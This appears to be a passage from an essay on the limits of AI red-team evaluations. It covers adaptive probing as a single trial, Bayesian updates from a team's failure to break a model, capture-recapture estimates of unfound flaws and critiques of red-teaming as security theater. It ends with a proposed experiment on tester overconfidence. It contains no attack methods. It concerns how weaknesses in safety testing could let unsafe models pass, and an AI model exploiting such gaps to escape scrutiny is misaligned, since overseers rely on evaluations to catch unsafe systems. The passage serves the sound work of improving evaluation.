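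Choosing tests one after another creates a further problem. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred.

That one trial can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would break an unsafe system 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, so someone who put the chance at 50 per cent should lower it to 10 per cent. But if the team would break an acceptable system 85 per cent of the time, its failure should lower the estimate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

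A skilled team's failure to find anything can therefore justify more confidence than a long series of routine tests, but only if someone knows how often the team succeeds. A developer can measure this by having the team attack a system that is known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their teams succeed against them.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

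Two teams can estimate how much they have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 15 flaws, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, the total is

20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain unseen.

This estimate assumes that the teams work independently, the system stays the same, and someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. It also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is seldom true. Suppose the system has 10 obvious flaws and 100 subtle ones. The first team finds all the obvious flaws and 10 subtle ones, and the second finds 5 obvious flaws and 10 subtle ones. By chance, one subtle flaw is on both lists. The counts are again 20, 15 and 6, but 81 flaws remain unseen.

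Free choice can bias the estimate in either direction. If both teams choose easy targets, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If one team specialises in privacy and the other in medical advice, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. The estimate is also imprecise when the overlap is small, since 4 shared flaws would have given a total of 75 and 9 would have given 33.

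The calculation leaves out flaws that neither team would ever look for. Two English-speaking teams, for example, could agree closely about a system that fails in Swahili. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related method and likewise warns that its estimates cover only what its sampling process could reach.

### Recommending release

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. Red-teamers found problematic behaviour in every exercise, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold a model. The researchers argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

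A developer may have fixed what red-teamers found before releasing a model, so the release doesn't prove that the exercise was just for show. But outsiders often could not tell, because companies disclosed few details of their repairs. Feffer and colleagues also report that red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they acknowledge that companies may test effectively in private. They criticise what people conclude from red-teaming more than the testing itself.

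They also doubt that testers have much influence over release. Because its employer wants to sell the model, an internal team may never recommend blocking it. An external team may recommend blocking it but be unable to enforce that. Testers whose recommendations cannot change the decision have something close to a placebo say, which may reassure the public rather than the testers.

Later work has mostly accepted these concerns. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that repeating the tests may not widen their coverage if the developer assembles the team in the same way each time. Even Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), calls some scepticism about current practice healthy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that the team's make-up and instructions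 can change which risks it covers.

### Do testers become too confident?

No published study appears to have measured red-teamers' confidence in a system before and after they tested it, so the claim that having a say inflates confidence seems untested for red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their reviewers about feelings such as nervousness, but not about how safe the model seemed.

The nearest measurement comes from a two-day design workshop with 12 people rather than from red-teaming (*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, 2026). Participants' average trust in information from chatbots fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while their general attitude to AI became more favourable. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show that taking part caused either change.

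Choosing their own attacks could lower or raise red-teamers' confidence in a system. Testers who repeatedly break a system have vivid evidence against it, and people who corrected a face detector's errors came to trust it less. But those who work hard and find nothing may conclude that there is little to find, especially if the effort makes them value their own search more. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers usually remained confident in code whose hidden defects they had missed.

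An experiment could let some testers choose their attacks and pair each with a yoked control, who follows the same exchanges but chooses nothing. Before and after the session, both would estimate how often the system fails on a separate random sample of requests, and the researchers would measure the actual rate. If the testers underestimated the failure rate by more than their controls did after the session, choosing the attacks would have inflated their confidence. The experiment should include a system that is hard to break, because testers who keep failing are the most likely to trust it too much.
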